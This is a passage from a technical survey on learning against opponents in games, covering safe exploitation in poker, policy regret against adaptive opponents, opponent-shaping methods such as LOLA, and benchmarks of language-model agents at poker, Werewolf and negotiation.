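Few learners can observe 5 million hands. Johanson and Bowling (2009) later found in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* that restricted responses fail when the model is built from too little data. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, trusting the model more made the response easier to exploit and less profitable against the real opponent. The model was least accurate in situations where the opponent had never been observed. It assumed that the opponent would always call in those situations, so the response was designed to exploit a habit the opponent didn't have.

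Johanson and Bowling's solution is to set the degree of trust separately for each information set. In one version, an information set with n observations gets

w(I) = w_max · n / (n + 1).

In the data biased response, the learner trusts its model more as it gathers observations. With no observations it prepares for the worst, with one its trust is half the maximum, w_max, and with nine it is 90% of the maximum. This method avoided the earlier losses. A similar version increases trust linearly until the tenth observation. It gained very little from 100 or 1,000 hands, but it also became only slightly easier to exploit as long as w_max was below 1.

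### Setting a limit on the loss

Both methods control risk by adjusting how much the learner trusts its model of the opponent, but the learner finds out how much it could lose at a given setting only by measuring the result. Li and Huang require that measurement before a response is played. Their program starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in broad groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only when a confidence interval clearly excludes chance, and then assumes the smallest difference that the interval allows. It uses this cautious model to calculate a restricted response. Before playing the response, it calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and discards it if the amount exceeds a fixed limit.

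The check doesn't use the model, so a wrong model can reduce the program's gains but can't make its expected loss exceed the budget. This holds even against an opponent that changes its strategy or knows the program's policy.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em with a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, playing 800 hands against each of 24 opponents. Twelve opponents had one or two glaring weaknesses, and the other twelve deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play in the last fifth of each match, and the highest exploitability of any policy used.

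| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response within the budget | 0.209 | 0.15 |

The coin toss used the same model and earned about as much, but it exposed the learner to a possible loss nearly 14 times as large. A best response takes extreme actions to profit from small differences, and playing it half the time still carries half the risk of those actions. A restricted response avoids most of them. Against one opponent that called too often, it could achieve 46% of the possible gain with 6% of the best response's exploitability.

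The budget also protected the program from opponents that set traps. One opponent played badly on purpose, waited for the program to respond, and then switched to the best reply. Against this opponent, the program lost 0.009 chips per hand overall; without the budget, it lost 1.25. Another opponent calculated a new best reply whenever the program changed its policy. In its worst hand, the program's expected loss was 0.063, exactly the limit it had calculated for the policy it was using. Without the budget, it lost an average of 1.79.

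Because of this caution, the program often does nothing. It captured only about 18% of the available gain and made a clear profit against 13 of the 24 opponents. Small deviations take a long time to confirm. If an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10%, the program needs about 1,000 observations in that group of situations to confirm the difference, and 800 hands provide only tens. Of the twelve opponents that deviated slightly everywhere, it responded to one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000.

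A learner can also earn its budget during play. Li and Huang cite work by Ganzfried and Sandholm in which the amount at risk depends on the history of the match. If an opponent's mistakes have already given the learner 5 chips more than the value of the game, averaged over the luck of the cards, the learner can risk 5 chips on exploiting the opponent and still expect at least the game's value overall. The courier can never build up such a reserve with its security mix, because that mix earns 3.75 against every opponent.

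All these guarantees are hard to extend to full-size games. Safe exploitation usually requires the learner to earn at least the value of the game, but in no-limit hold'em even the starting policy is only an approximate equilibrium and guarantees less than that. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) therefore proposes measuring safety against the starting policy's own worst case. For example, a courier that started by choosing L with probability 0.35 would have to guarantee 3.5 a round instead of 3.75.

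The worst case is also hard to calculate in large games. Li and Huang's check takes about three milliseconds in Leduc, but it has to go through the entire game. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) points out that methods for adapting to an opponent have mostly relied on solving the full game, which is impossible for the largest games. Local best response can't replace the exact check because it gives only a lower bound on exploitability, which can prove that a policy exceeds a budget but not that it stays within it.

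## Learning against opponents that adapt

A safe policy limits what a learner can lose when its opponent changes strategy, but it does not account for what the learner could gain by influencing those changes. If the opponent reacts to the learner, each policy the learner tries affects how the opponent plays later. To judge the learner's choices, we need to know how the opponent would have played if the learner had behaved differently.

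### External regret and policy regret

Suppose that a learner and an opponent meet for T episodes, each a complete run of a game. In episode t the learner uses policy πₜ, and the opponent uses the strategy fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ), which may depend on every policy the learner has used so far. External regret is the learner's shortfall against the best single policy, with the opponent's strategies held fixed:

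R(T) = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ)) − V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ))].

Regret matching keeps this quantity low. Policy regret lets the opponent respond to the alternative policy as well:

PR(T) = max over π of Σₜ [V(π, fₜ(π, …, π)) − V(πₜ, fₜ(π₁, …, πₜ))].

The two can disagree completely. Suppose that in each round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. The opponent plays tit-for-tat for 100 rounds, and we compare the learner with the two simplest policies, always cooperating and always defecting.

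| Learner's behaviour | Total reward | External regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 104 | 0 | 196 |
| Always cooperates | 300 | 200 | 0 |

The defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. Defecting was the best reply to the opponent's moves, so the learner has no external regret, but the opponent defected in those 99 rounds only because the learner did. The cooperator earns almost three times as much, yet its external regret is 200, because defecting against 100 rounds of cooperation would have earned 500. A learner that used regret matching would soon defect in every round, since defecting earns more than cooperating whichever move the opponent makes.

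In the courier game, external regret can make a sound policy look bad. Suppose the courier plays its security mix and the rival always stands at L. The courier earns 3.75 a round when gate R would have earned 6, so its external regret is 2.25 a round. But if the rival knows the courier's policy and responds optimally, a courier that always used R would find the rival there. The courier can earn at most 3.75 a round against such a rival, so the security mix has zero policy regret. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, point out that low policy regret against such an opponent means learning to play an equilibrium.

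### A fixed opponent with a memory

Learning can be hard even if the opponent uses the same strategy in every episode. Liu and colleagues prove that if that strategy depends on what happened earlier in the episode, regret can grow exponentially with the episode's length.

Their proof makes the opponent work like a combination lock. Suppose an episode has 10 steps and the learner picks one of four actions at each. The opponent remembers these actions and gives the learner a reward of 1 at the end if they match a secret sequence, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets no earlier feedback on whether its actions are correct. There are 4¹⁰ sequences, or about a million, and each failed attempt rules out only one, so the learner will need about half a million attempts on average. Each extra step makes the search four times as long.

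This game can be as hard to learn as a POMDP, even though the learner sees the whole state and all the opponent's actions, because the opponent's memory can serve as a hidden state. Liu and colleagues show that a game of similar size can imitate any POMDP if the opponent chooses what the learner sees next with the same probabilities as the POMDP. An opponent without such a memory can be just as hard to learn against if it secretly picks one of several simple strategies at the start of each episode.

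Another of their lower bounds reflects the benchmark more than the learner. Suppose the opponent tosses a coin 21 times in each episode, and the learner earns 1 if it guesses the last toss. No learner can average more than 0.5 per episode. Over 1,000 episodes, however, nearly every episode will start with a different sequence of 20 tosses. A policy that happened to pair each sequence with the right final guess would have earned almost 1,000, so the learner's regret is about 500 even though no learner could have played better. The combination lock is a more serious problem, because the secret sequence would keep working in future episodes.

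Liu and colleagues also show that if the opponent reveals its full strategy after each episode, a learner can keep its external regret to the order of √T, measured against policies that depend only on the current state and step.

### Knowing the strategy but not what the opponent sees

In a partially observable game, a learner that never sees what its opponent observes or does can have regret that grows exponentially, even if it knows the opponent's fixed strategy exactly. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin (2022) prove this in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games*. Their construction is essentially the following game.

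A courier starts in the north or the south of a city with equal probability and passes 20 junctions, taking one of two streets at each. A hidden camera on one street in every pair shows a rival which half of the city the courier is in. At the end, the rival guesses the half, and the courier earns 1 if the guess is wrong. The rival guesses correctly if the courier has passed a camera, and otherwise always guesses north. The courier knows all this except where the cameras are.

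The best policy avoids every camera and earns 0.5 on average, because the rival's guess is then wrong whenever the courier is in the south. But only about one in a million routes through the south has no cameras. After a failed trip there, the courier knows only that its route had at least one camera. It learns nothing from a trip through the north, because the rival guesses correctly either way. The courier will make about a million trips, on average, before it earns anything.

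If the courier could watch a replay of what the rival saw, a single trip through the south would reveal every camera there, because each pair of streets has exactly one. Liu, Szepesvári and Jin prove that with such replays, a learner can keep its shortfall against its security value to the order of √T, whatever the opponent does. Their result requires the players' combined observations to reveal enough about the state at each step. Poker and video games often provide replays, but a company defending its network can't normally see what an intruder saw.

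### Opponents that never forget

Learning is also harder when opponents change between episodes because of what the learner did. Nguyen-Tang and Arora prove that if the opponent's memory is unlimited, no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T, the number of episodes.

Every learner has some policy that it is most likely to start with. Suppose an opponent treats the learner harshly forever if it starts with that policy, and generously forever if it starts with any other. Suppose also that the learner can earn at most 1 per episode under harsh treatment and 2 under generous treatment. If it starts with its most likely policy, it earns at least 1 less per episode than it could have, whatever it does later. Its external regret can still be zero, because it may be playing the best response to harsh treatment.

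An opponent can be hard to learn against even if its memory is short. It might respond only to the learner's current policy, always by the same rule, but reward only one secret policy. In a game with two actions, three states and five steps, there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies, and the learner may have to try nearly all of them. Seeing the opponent's strategy after each episode wouldn't help, because it doesn't show how the opponent would respond to a policy the learner hasn't tried.

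Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore assume that the opponent is consistent, meaning that if two policies do the same thing in a given state at a given step, the opponent responds to both in the same way in that state and step. The learner can then learn the opponent's response to each combination of step, state and action separately. In the small game, the learner has 5 · 3 · 2 = 30 responses to learn if the opponent responds only to the current policy. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give algorithms whose policy regret grows in proportion to √T against consistent opponents that have limited memory and follow an unchanging rule.

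### An algorithm for games with hidden states

Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, extends this result to games in which the learner doesn't see the state. The main assumptions are:

- Bounded memory. The opponent's strategy is a fixed function of the learner's last m policies, including the current one. If the learner keeps to one policy for m episodes, the opponent's response settles.
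- Smooth responses. Policies that look similar to the opponent must get similar responses. If S(π) is the learner's expected behaviour under policy π, given what the opponent has observed, then changing one policy to another can change the opponent's action probabilities by at most a constant L times the change in S.
- Informative observations. If two models of the game differ in a way that affects play, the difference must show up in what the learner observes over the next few steps.

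The camera game doesn't meet the last condition. A camera affects only the rival's guess at the end, and it has no effect if another camera has already shown the courier.

The algorithm divides play into epochs and uses one policy in each:

1. Find the model of the game and of the opponent's reactions that best fits all the recorded data. Keep every other model that fits nearly as well.
2. Among these models, find the one that promises the learner the highest reward, and choose the policy that would earn it.
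3. Play this policy for m − 1 episodes without recording anything, so that the opponent's response can settle.
4. Keep playing it and record the results, for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
5. End the epoch early if the chosen model comes to fit the data much worse than the best one.

Choosing the most favourable model makes the learner explore, because the resulting policy either achieves the predicted reward or produces data that contradict the model. Without the early stop, the learner could spend a large share of its episodes on a policy chosen on poor evidence.

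A learner needs to keep one policy for a while because an opponent like tit-for-tat takes time to respond. If the learner alternates between cooperating and defecting, it never finds out what steady cooperation would earn. Each change of policy also adds episodes that go unrecorded while the opponent adjusts, so the learner should change policy only rarely.

Arora proves that, with high probability, the algorithm's policy regret is at most of the order of

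H · √(β · d · T) + m · H · log T,

leaving out constants and some logarithms. H is the number of steps in an episode. β reflects how many models the data might have to rule out, and d is the Eluder dimension, which roughly measures how many times a new policy can surprise a learner whose model has fitted everything so far. Since the main term grows with √T, a learner that plays four times as many episodes has twice the total regret but half the regret per episode.

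No algorithm can improve the regret bound's dependence on T and d. To prove this, Arora uses a game in which the opponent does nothing. The learner chooses among d slot machines, one of which pays slightly more than the rest, by an amount proportional to √(d/T). With 10 machines and 100,000 episodes, the difference is on the order of 0.01. The learner needs about all of its episodes to find the better machine, and by then its regret is on the order of √(dT), or 1,000. The upper and lower bounds depend differently on H and m, so the lowest achievable regret against an opponent with a longer memory is still unknown.

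### How often the assumptions hold

Bounded memory is plausible when encounters are brief and anonymous. A driver who meets a self-driving car once can react only to what it does then. Intruders who probe the same network for years may remember much more. Arora also covers opponents whose memories fade gradually, but the learner then needs a longer settling period. If an opponent's memory of each policy shrinks by 10% per episode, a learner planning for 10,000 episodes must play each new policy for about 100 episodes before it starts recording.

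The smoothness condition rules out some very simple opponents, and it makes the theorem fit somewhat erratic opponents better than perfectly rational ones. A rival that always makes the best reply to the courier's policy stands at R if the courier uses L with probability 0.37, and at L if the probability is 0.38. An arbitrarily small change of policy around 0.375 can cause this switch, so no constant satisfies the condition. A rival that follows the noisy-rationality formula with β = 0.5 does satisfy it, since the change from 0.37 to 0.38 moves its probability of standing at L by only about 0.02.

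The opponent's rule for reacting must also stay the same, and the learner must include the true game and the true rule among the models it considers. This second condition resembles the "grain of truth" condition that rational learners must meet to predict each other. An opponent that finds, halfway through, a better way to learn would break both conditions.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee may take too many episodes to be useful. One example is a game with 10 hidden states, 10 steps, and three actions and five possible observations for each player, in which observations take two steps to become informative. Arora's formulas give a d of about 5.6 million and a β of about 100,000, again leaving out constants and logarithms. The bound falls below the largest possible regret only after more than 500 billion episodes. The algorithm might do much better than its bound, but Arora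 gives no efficient way to run it in general. Finding the most favourable model and policy is at least as hard as planning in a POMDP.

### Partners that adapt

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) show in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that these problems remain even if the other agent wants to cooperate.

In one example, a learner chooses between two actions, and its partner has one of two strategies. Under the first strategy, the partner gives the learner 2 a round for as long as the learner uses the first action, but switches permanently to a safe choice worth 1 if the learner ever uses the second. The other strategy is the same with the two actions swapped. A learner that knew its partner's strategy would earn 2 a round, but one that didn't couldn't guarantee an average of more than 1.5, because its first move might be the wrong one.

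It is easy to show that a learner can fail against such an unforgiving partner, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners that always forgive, which they call "open-ended". With these partners, if the learner commits to one action forever, its average reward approaches the same value no matter what happened before. But forgiveness may take longer and longer. For example, a partner that uses fictitious play responds to the learner's most frequent action so far. In a game where both players must choose the same action, a learner that has used the first action for 1,000 rounds must use the second for more than 1,000 before its partner follows. If it tests the second action for only 500 rounds, it will conclude that the action is worthless. Many learning algorithms assume that some fixed testing period is long enough, which is false even for this ordinary partner.

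The impossibility proof uses a game with N actions in which both players get 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner knows the learner's algorithm and exploits it in one of two ways.

- If the learner eventually settles on an action, the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. From then on, it rewards a single action, the one that the learner was least likely to settle on. Whenever the learner uses that action, the partner matches it in the next round, and otherwise the partner keeps playing at random.
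- If the learner never stops exploring, the partner works out how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action. It plays at random for that long and only then starts to match. The learner nearly always leaves too early, though it could have earned 1 a round by staying with any action at all.

With 10 actions, a learner that settles can lose at least 0.8 a round on average compared with the best fixed action, and one that keeps exploring can lose 0.9. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that even a learner that chooses at random between settling and exploring can lose at least 0.32 against some open-ended partner. All three figures are approximate, because the partner can push the loss arbitrarily close to them without quite reaching them.

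These partners count as cooperative only because some fixed action would work well with them. They act to frustrate one particular algorithm, even though this lowers a reward they are supposed to share. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore suggest assuming that a partner adapts rationally given the common goal. Like Norman's reply to Nachbar's theorem, this suggestion is less convincing in a real conflict, where an opponent may have good reason to frustrate the learner.

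### Steering how the opponent learns

Policy regret compares the learner with a fixed policy. A learner whose opponent is also learning can change its own policy to influence what the opponent learns. Researchers call this opponent shaping. The best-known method is learning with opponent-learning awareness, or LOLA, which Jakob Foerster and colleagues published in 2018.

Let u be a parameter of the learner's policy, such as the probability of an action, and w a parameter of the opponent's strategy. Their expected rewards are V₁(u, w) and V₂(u, w). An ordinary learner changes u in the direction that raises V₁, given by ∂V₁/∂u, and treats w as fixed. LOLA assumes that the opponent is an ordinary learner about to take a step of its own,

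Δw = η · ∂V₂/∂w,

where η is the size of the step. The learner tries to increase its reward after this step, which for small steps is approximately

V₁(u, w + Δw) ≈ V₁(u, w) + Δw · ∂V₁/∂w.

Δw depends on u, because the learner's policy affects which changes pay off for the opponent. Taking the derivative through Δw gives the LOLA update. The learner changes u in the direction

∂V₁/∂u + η · ∂V₁/∂w · ∂²V₂/∂u∂w.

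The added term multiplies the learner's gain from a change in the opponent's strategy by the learner's influence on that change. The full derivative has one more term, which the original method leaves out. When there are many parameters, the single derivatives become vectors and a matrix.

In the courier game, u is x, the courier's probability of choosing L, and w is y, the rival's. The update direction is

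10 − 16y + 16η · (6 − 16x).

Without the last term, a courier and a rival that both learn in small steps circle the equilibrium without reaching it. The last term is zero at x = 0.375, positive below it and negative above it, so it pulls the courier towards its security mix. This turns the circle into an inward spiral, as long as η is small and the players' actual steps are even smaller.

The effect is quite different in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that with probability r the learner copies the opponent's last move, and that it otherwise defects. The opponent cooperates with probability c in every round. The average rewards are then

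V₁ = 1 − rc + 4c − rc² and V₂ = 1 − c + 4rc − rc².

For a fixed c, copying only reduces the learner's reward, since ∂V₁/∂r = −c − c². An ordinary learner therefore stops copying, and the opponent then has no reason to cooperate. If both start at 0.5 and take steps of 0.1 times the derivative, they reach permanent defection after 11 steps. A LOLA learner takes into account that copying gives the opponent a reason to cooperate. The table shows where the players end up with η = 0.1.

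| Who uses LOLA | r | c | Learner's reward | Opponent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Learner only | 0.35 | 0.58 | 3.00 | 1.12 |
| Both | 0.48 | 0.55 | 2.80 | 1.37 |

When only the learner uses LOLA, it cooperates in about 20% of rounds, just enough to keep the opponent cooperating more than half the time. The opponent gains almost nothing compared with mutual defection, so this is closer to extortion than to partnership.

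In this example, only the learner can respond to the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues let both players respond to the previous round. In their version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 a round and mutual defection gives each −2. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by learning something close to tit-for-tat.

LOLA requires V₂, which depends on the opponent's goal, and the learner often doesn't know that goal. If the courier mistakes a friend for a rival, the added term has the wrong sign, and the courier moves towards its security mix when it should settle on L. The learner also has to know or estimate the opponent's current strategy and assume that the opponent learns by small steps of a known size.

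Later methods drop some of these requirements. Model-free opponent shaping, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, doesn't need the opponent's reward function or its derivatives. The learner plays against an opponent throughout the opponent's learning, then starts again with a fresh copy, and finds out by trial and error how to influence what the opponent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned to extort ordinary learners. The method requires an opponent whose learning it can restart many times, which is easy in a simulation but rarely possible with a real adversary.

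### When both sides steer

A LOLA learner assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, so when two LOLA learners meet, both are wrong, just as two level-k reasoners are. One could add a learner that expects a LOLA opponent, then another that expects that learner, but the updates may never settle. In 2022 Timon Willi and colleagues trained update rules that were consistent, meaning that each correctly anticipated the other. Earlier work had suggested that inconsistency causes a known fault of LOLA, that it can move players away from a stable outcome they would otherwise have kept. Willi and colleagues proved that consistent rules can have the same fault. In 2019 Alistair Letcher and colleagues had traced the fault to "arrogant" learners, each of which assumes that the other will give way. To correct it, they reduced the part of the update that steers the opponent whenever it conflicted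 with ordinary learning.

Anna and Ben, who want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, could both show this arrogance. If Anna always goes to the concert, Ben will eventually learn to go there too. But if Ben always goes to the match for the same reason, both will spend their evenings alone for as long as neither gives in, and each might have done better with a partner who was easier to teach.

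Mutual steering often has a better result in the prisoner's dilemma. When Lu and colleagues trained two steering agents together, the agents cooperated, although agents trained by the same method had extorted ordinary learners. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) offers an explanation and removes the need to tell an agent how its opponent learns. Its agents are sequence models, which predict what comes next from a long record of play. They train against varied opponents and so learn to work out whom they are facing and adapt within a single episode. Because they adapt, other agents can extort them. When two such agents train together, each tries to extort the other, and this mutual pressure leads them to cooperate.

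This route to cooperation differs from that of the self-predicting agents, which cooperate because they treat their own actions as evidence about a similar opponent. It works only if both sides can learn and both can gain from cooperating. An agent that never changes its strategy can't be steered, and a zero-sum game has no cooperative outcome.

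## How language-model agents handle opponents with hidden aims

Most of the programs described so far practised their game, often for millions of rounds. An agent built on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, usually has no such practice. It receives the rules and the record of play in a prompt and writes its next move as text. Its neural network doesn't change during the match, so it can adapt to an opponent only by using what the prompt contains. It can also express its estimate of the opponent in words, such as "bids high when short of water", instead of a table of probabilities.

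An early example is Cicero, which reached human-level play in 2022 in Diplomacy, a board game where players negotiate alliances. *SOM* reports that Cicero predicted other players' moves by using a language model to infer their beliefs and intentions.

A win rate combines several abilities. The agent has to state correctly what its opponent wants or holds, act on that statement, and avoid habits the opponent could exploit. A courier that has just met the other agent at gate L could correctly put the chance that it is a rival at 0.758 and then go through L anyway. Or the courier could switch gates in a regular pattern, which a rival would soon learn.

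### A written model of the opponent

*SOM*, presented at a conference in May 2026, represents an opponent with a structural causal model, a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. At first, an arrow runs from everything the agent can observe to the opponent's next action. After each practice round, the program updates the graph:

1. The language model writes an explanation of the opponent's latest action.
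2. A second prompt turns the explanation into a chain that runs from an observation to the action, with at most one step in between.
3. If that step means the same as one already in the graph, its count goes up by 1. Otherwise the program adds it.
4. The program keeps the two steps with the highest counts and deletes the rest.

To predict the next action, the language model follows the arrows, inferring each item from its causes. It also receives examples of earlier reasoning about the same opponent, which the program saves only when the prediction was correct. Wrong reasoning can still produce a correct prediction, and *SOM* acknowledges that the arrows are not verified causes.

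One test was a version of the number game described earlier, with five players, whole numbers from 1 to 100 and a target of 80% of the average. The graph for one opponent linked the last average to an estimate of the next average, and the opponent's past choices to an "adjustment strategy". The estimate and the strategy both led to the opponent's next number. In another test, players bid for the water they needed to survive, and the graph linked an opponent's health to its urgency.

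GPT-4o, a 2024 model, controlled all the players in the main comparison. The table gives averages over seven groups of opponents, which used these methods or a random mixture of them. Ties count as wins, so in the number game five equally good players would each win about 20% to 30% of rounds.

| Method | Number game, rounds won | Auction, rounds survived |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 8% | 5.1 |
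| Exploring several lines of reasoning | 22% | 5.3 |
| Written notes on past mistakes | 34% | 5.2 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 35% | 5.8 |
| Level-k reasoning | 45% | 7.1 |
| SOM | 53% | 7.8 |

SOM also won more often than the other methods in Undercover, a game in which one of four players has a different secret word and the others try to identify that player.

Better prediction may explain only part of the gain. Against opponents that reasoned step by step, a model with the simplest graph mispredicted their numbers by 30.4% on average and won 19% of rounds. Adding the intermediate steps to the graph cut the error only to 27.1% but raised the win rate to 51%. Either small improvements in prediction matter a great deal in this game, or the graph also helped the model choose its own number.

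One model can use an estimate that another has written in words. When the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B received a graph and examples that GPT-4o had built, its win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31%. But building the graph took about 97,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per game, compared with 4,400 for GPT-4o alone. In the tests, the graph also stopped changing after five practice games, so the results don't show how well SOM would follow an opponent that later changed its strategy.

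### Poker against models and against an equilibrium

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) matched ten models available in February 2026 at two-player no-limit hold'em. Each model played 180,000 hands in matches of 100, with the full record of the match in its prompt. After every hand the organisers revealed both players' cards, even if someone had folded, which removes the main difficulty in estimating a poker player's strategy. GPT-5.2 came first, winning 46.6 big blinds per hundred hands, and GPT-5 mini came last, losing 94.9.

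Language models that succeeded against other language models did not succeed against Provost and colleagues' near-equilibrium program, which played 5,000 hands against each model. The table shows the results, in big blinds per hundred hands, for the three models that took part in both tests.

| Model | Against other language models | Against the near-equilibrium program |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |
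| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |

Grok 4 lost about as much to the program as a player who folds every hand (64.6). The settings differed, since players had twice as many chips against the program and each hand was separate. But Grok 4's winnings also came largely from weak opponents. It won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini, yet had a winning record against only three of the nine other models. It re-raised far more often than any other model, so it may have adapted to weak opponents, or its usual style may have suited them by chance.

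Newer models do better. *PokerSkill* tested several in April and May 2026. Unaided, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 ± 2.5 big blinds per hundred hands to the near-equilibrium program. With rules written by poker experts, it still clearly lost, but by 5.7 ± 2.1. A simple program that followed the rules without a language model lost 13.2 ± 1.9, so the rules and the model did much better together than either did alone. With the rules, Claude Opus 4.7's loss fell from 17.0 ± 2.8 to 8.7 ± 6.4. No humans played in these matches.

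In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026), a program based on counterfactual regret minimisation beat every language model tested at Leduc and limit hold'em. But GPT-4o beat two of three programs that learn by other methods and play further from equilibrium.

### Werewolf

In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, who know each other and eliminate a villager each night. By day everyone talks and votes on whom to expel. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 31,472 games among eight models. Their rating estimates how much a model changes its team's chance of winning, after adjusting for its role. Gemini 3 Pro came first, at 0.1%, and GPT-5 mini last, at −6.8%. The ranking was quite different in poker, where Gemini 3 Pro had lost money.

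Kelly (2026), writing for Google DeepMind in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, reports that the two leading models in Werewolf detected when players' public claims didn't match their votes. Both models are Google's, and Google helped to build the benchmark, though game results determine the ratings and no judge is involved.

Winning doesn't always require such inferences. Under the usual rules, villagers won 73.4% of test games in which Gemini 3 Pro played every role. The seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, could reveal its role and rely on the doctor's protection. Several rule changes, including a ban on protecting the same player two nights in a row, cut the villagers' win rate to 56.7%.

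A better win rate may also have little to do with the agent's beliefs. In *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave deepseek-chat agents a separate program's estimates of who the werewolves were. Across 200 pairs of games, the villagers won 39.0% with the estimates and 20.5% without. But the agents' choices matched the estimates only about 21% of the time, and giving the estimates only to the werewolves helped the villagers more than giving them only to the villagers. Gao and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to better beliefs.

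Even agents trained for the game still have difficulty working out roles. The best agent in *CaM-Wolf* (2026), built on Qwen2.5-72B, identified roles correctly 32.6% of the time. With every model tested, the werewolves won much more often than the villagers, which the paper attributes mainly to the villagers' failure to evaluate incomplete information.

### Negotiation with private valuations

A negotiator can reach a deal without knowing much about the other side. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a buyer privately values a house at $235,000 and a seller at $225,000. Any price in between leaves both better off, but at $226,000 the buyer gains $9,000 and the seller only $1,000. The number of deals reached doesn't measure how the gains are split. The study ran 100 negotiations with each of four small OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1-mini, to compare them with people who had bargained in the same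 setting. Each model played both sides, so its opponent shared its habits and was easier to predict than a stranger.

*PrefBench* (2026) measures profit as well as whether negotiators reach a deal. In 7,500 simulated negotiations, sellers tried to agree a price for customising a car without knowing how much the buyer would pay or how patient the buyer was. The language models could follow the rules and seek agreement but still bargain poorly for profit.

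*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares the behavior of nine models with equilibrium play in 2,160 negotiations between firms. In theory, whether a buyer should reveal its demand depends on how patient the two sides are. The experiment therefore varies patience, along with the buyer's type and who makes the first offer. The prompts describe the game but not the equilibrium strategy, so a model playing the buyer has to work out when to reveal its demand.

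### From a belief to an action

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) aimed to separate what a language model can infer from what it does. They studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in repeated two-action games, a form of Kuhn poker and a word game with a hidden impostor. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict hidden facts about a game from the language model's internal activity just before it chose an action. They also asked the language model for the same facts directly.

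In four of five tests, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers. Acting optimally on what the probes found would have raised the model's payoff in about 95% of games. A probe might be making the inference itself rather than reading it from the model, so Sobotka and colleagues trained similar predictors on the information in the prompt alone. These were nearly as accurate as the probes only in estimating the opponent's strategy, which mostly requires counting past actions. So the models held useful information that they didn't state or use. But adding the probes' findings to the prompt didn't consistently raise payoffs.

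Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, checked language models' stated beliefs and actions at nearly 1.2 million decisions in five small games. They used three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families, against four opponents. At each decision they asked the model for an action, then separately for the probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards or other private information. They compared these probabilities with the ones Bayes' rule gives if the opponent plays an equilibrium strategy.

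On average, the models would have had to shift 25 to 29 percentage points of probability to reach the correct answers. A courier would make an error of about that size if, after an encounter at L, it left its probability of facing a rival at 0.5 instead of raising it to 0.758. The models would have been more accurate if they had kept their initial odds. However, a correct belief about an opponent that wasn't playing an equilibrium could also count as an error.

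The models' actions were best responses to their own stated beliefs 39% to 53% of the time, compared with 36% to 38% for random choices. In the games where a model's actions mostly varied with the situation, Qwen beat chance by 19 percentage points and Mistral by 17, while OLMo was 4 points below it. Part of the mismatch between beliefs and actions may come from the questions, because only the question about beliefs told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent. Kingston and colleagues also gave the models a summary of past play, and in some tests a transcript of recent hands as well, but found no clear evidence that the models' responses improved over 2,000 hands.

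### Resisting exploitation

The near-equilibrium poker program doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it doesn't exploit many of their weaknesses. Provost and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 re-raised before the first shared cards only when it had one of the very best hands, so an observant opponent could fold to these re-raises. GPT-5.3 also mixed its actions much less than an equilibrium player would. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) notes that a model can explain poker accurately and still fail to play each action with the right frequency.

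Modelling the opponent can make a player easier to exploit. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) tested game-playing programs that language models had helped to develop. Adding a component that infers hidden information from the opponent's actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's Dice. An opponent can mislead such a program by choosing actions that suggest the wrong hand.

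Provost and colleagues expect language models to be highly exploitable, but their test doesn't measure exploitability. Researchers could test this directly by training an adversary against one fixed model, as others did with KataGo, but none of the contests described here included such training.

### Prompts, memorised games and small samples

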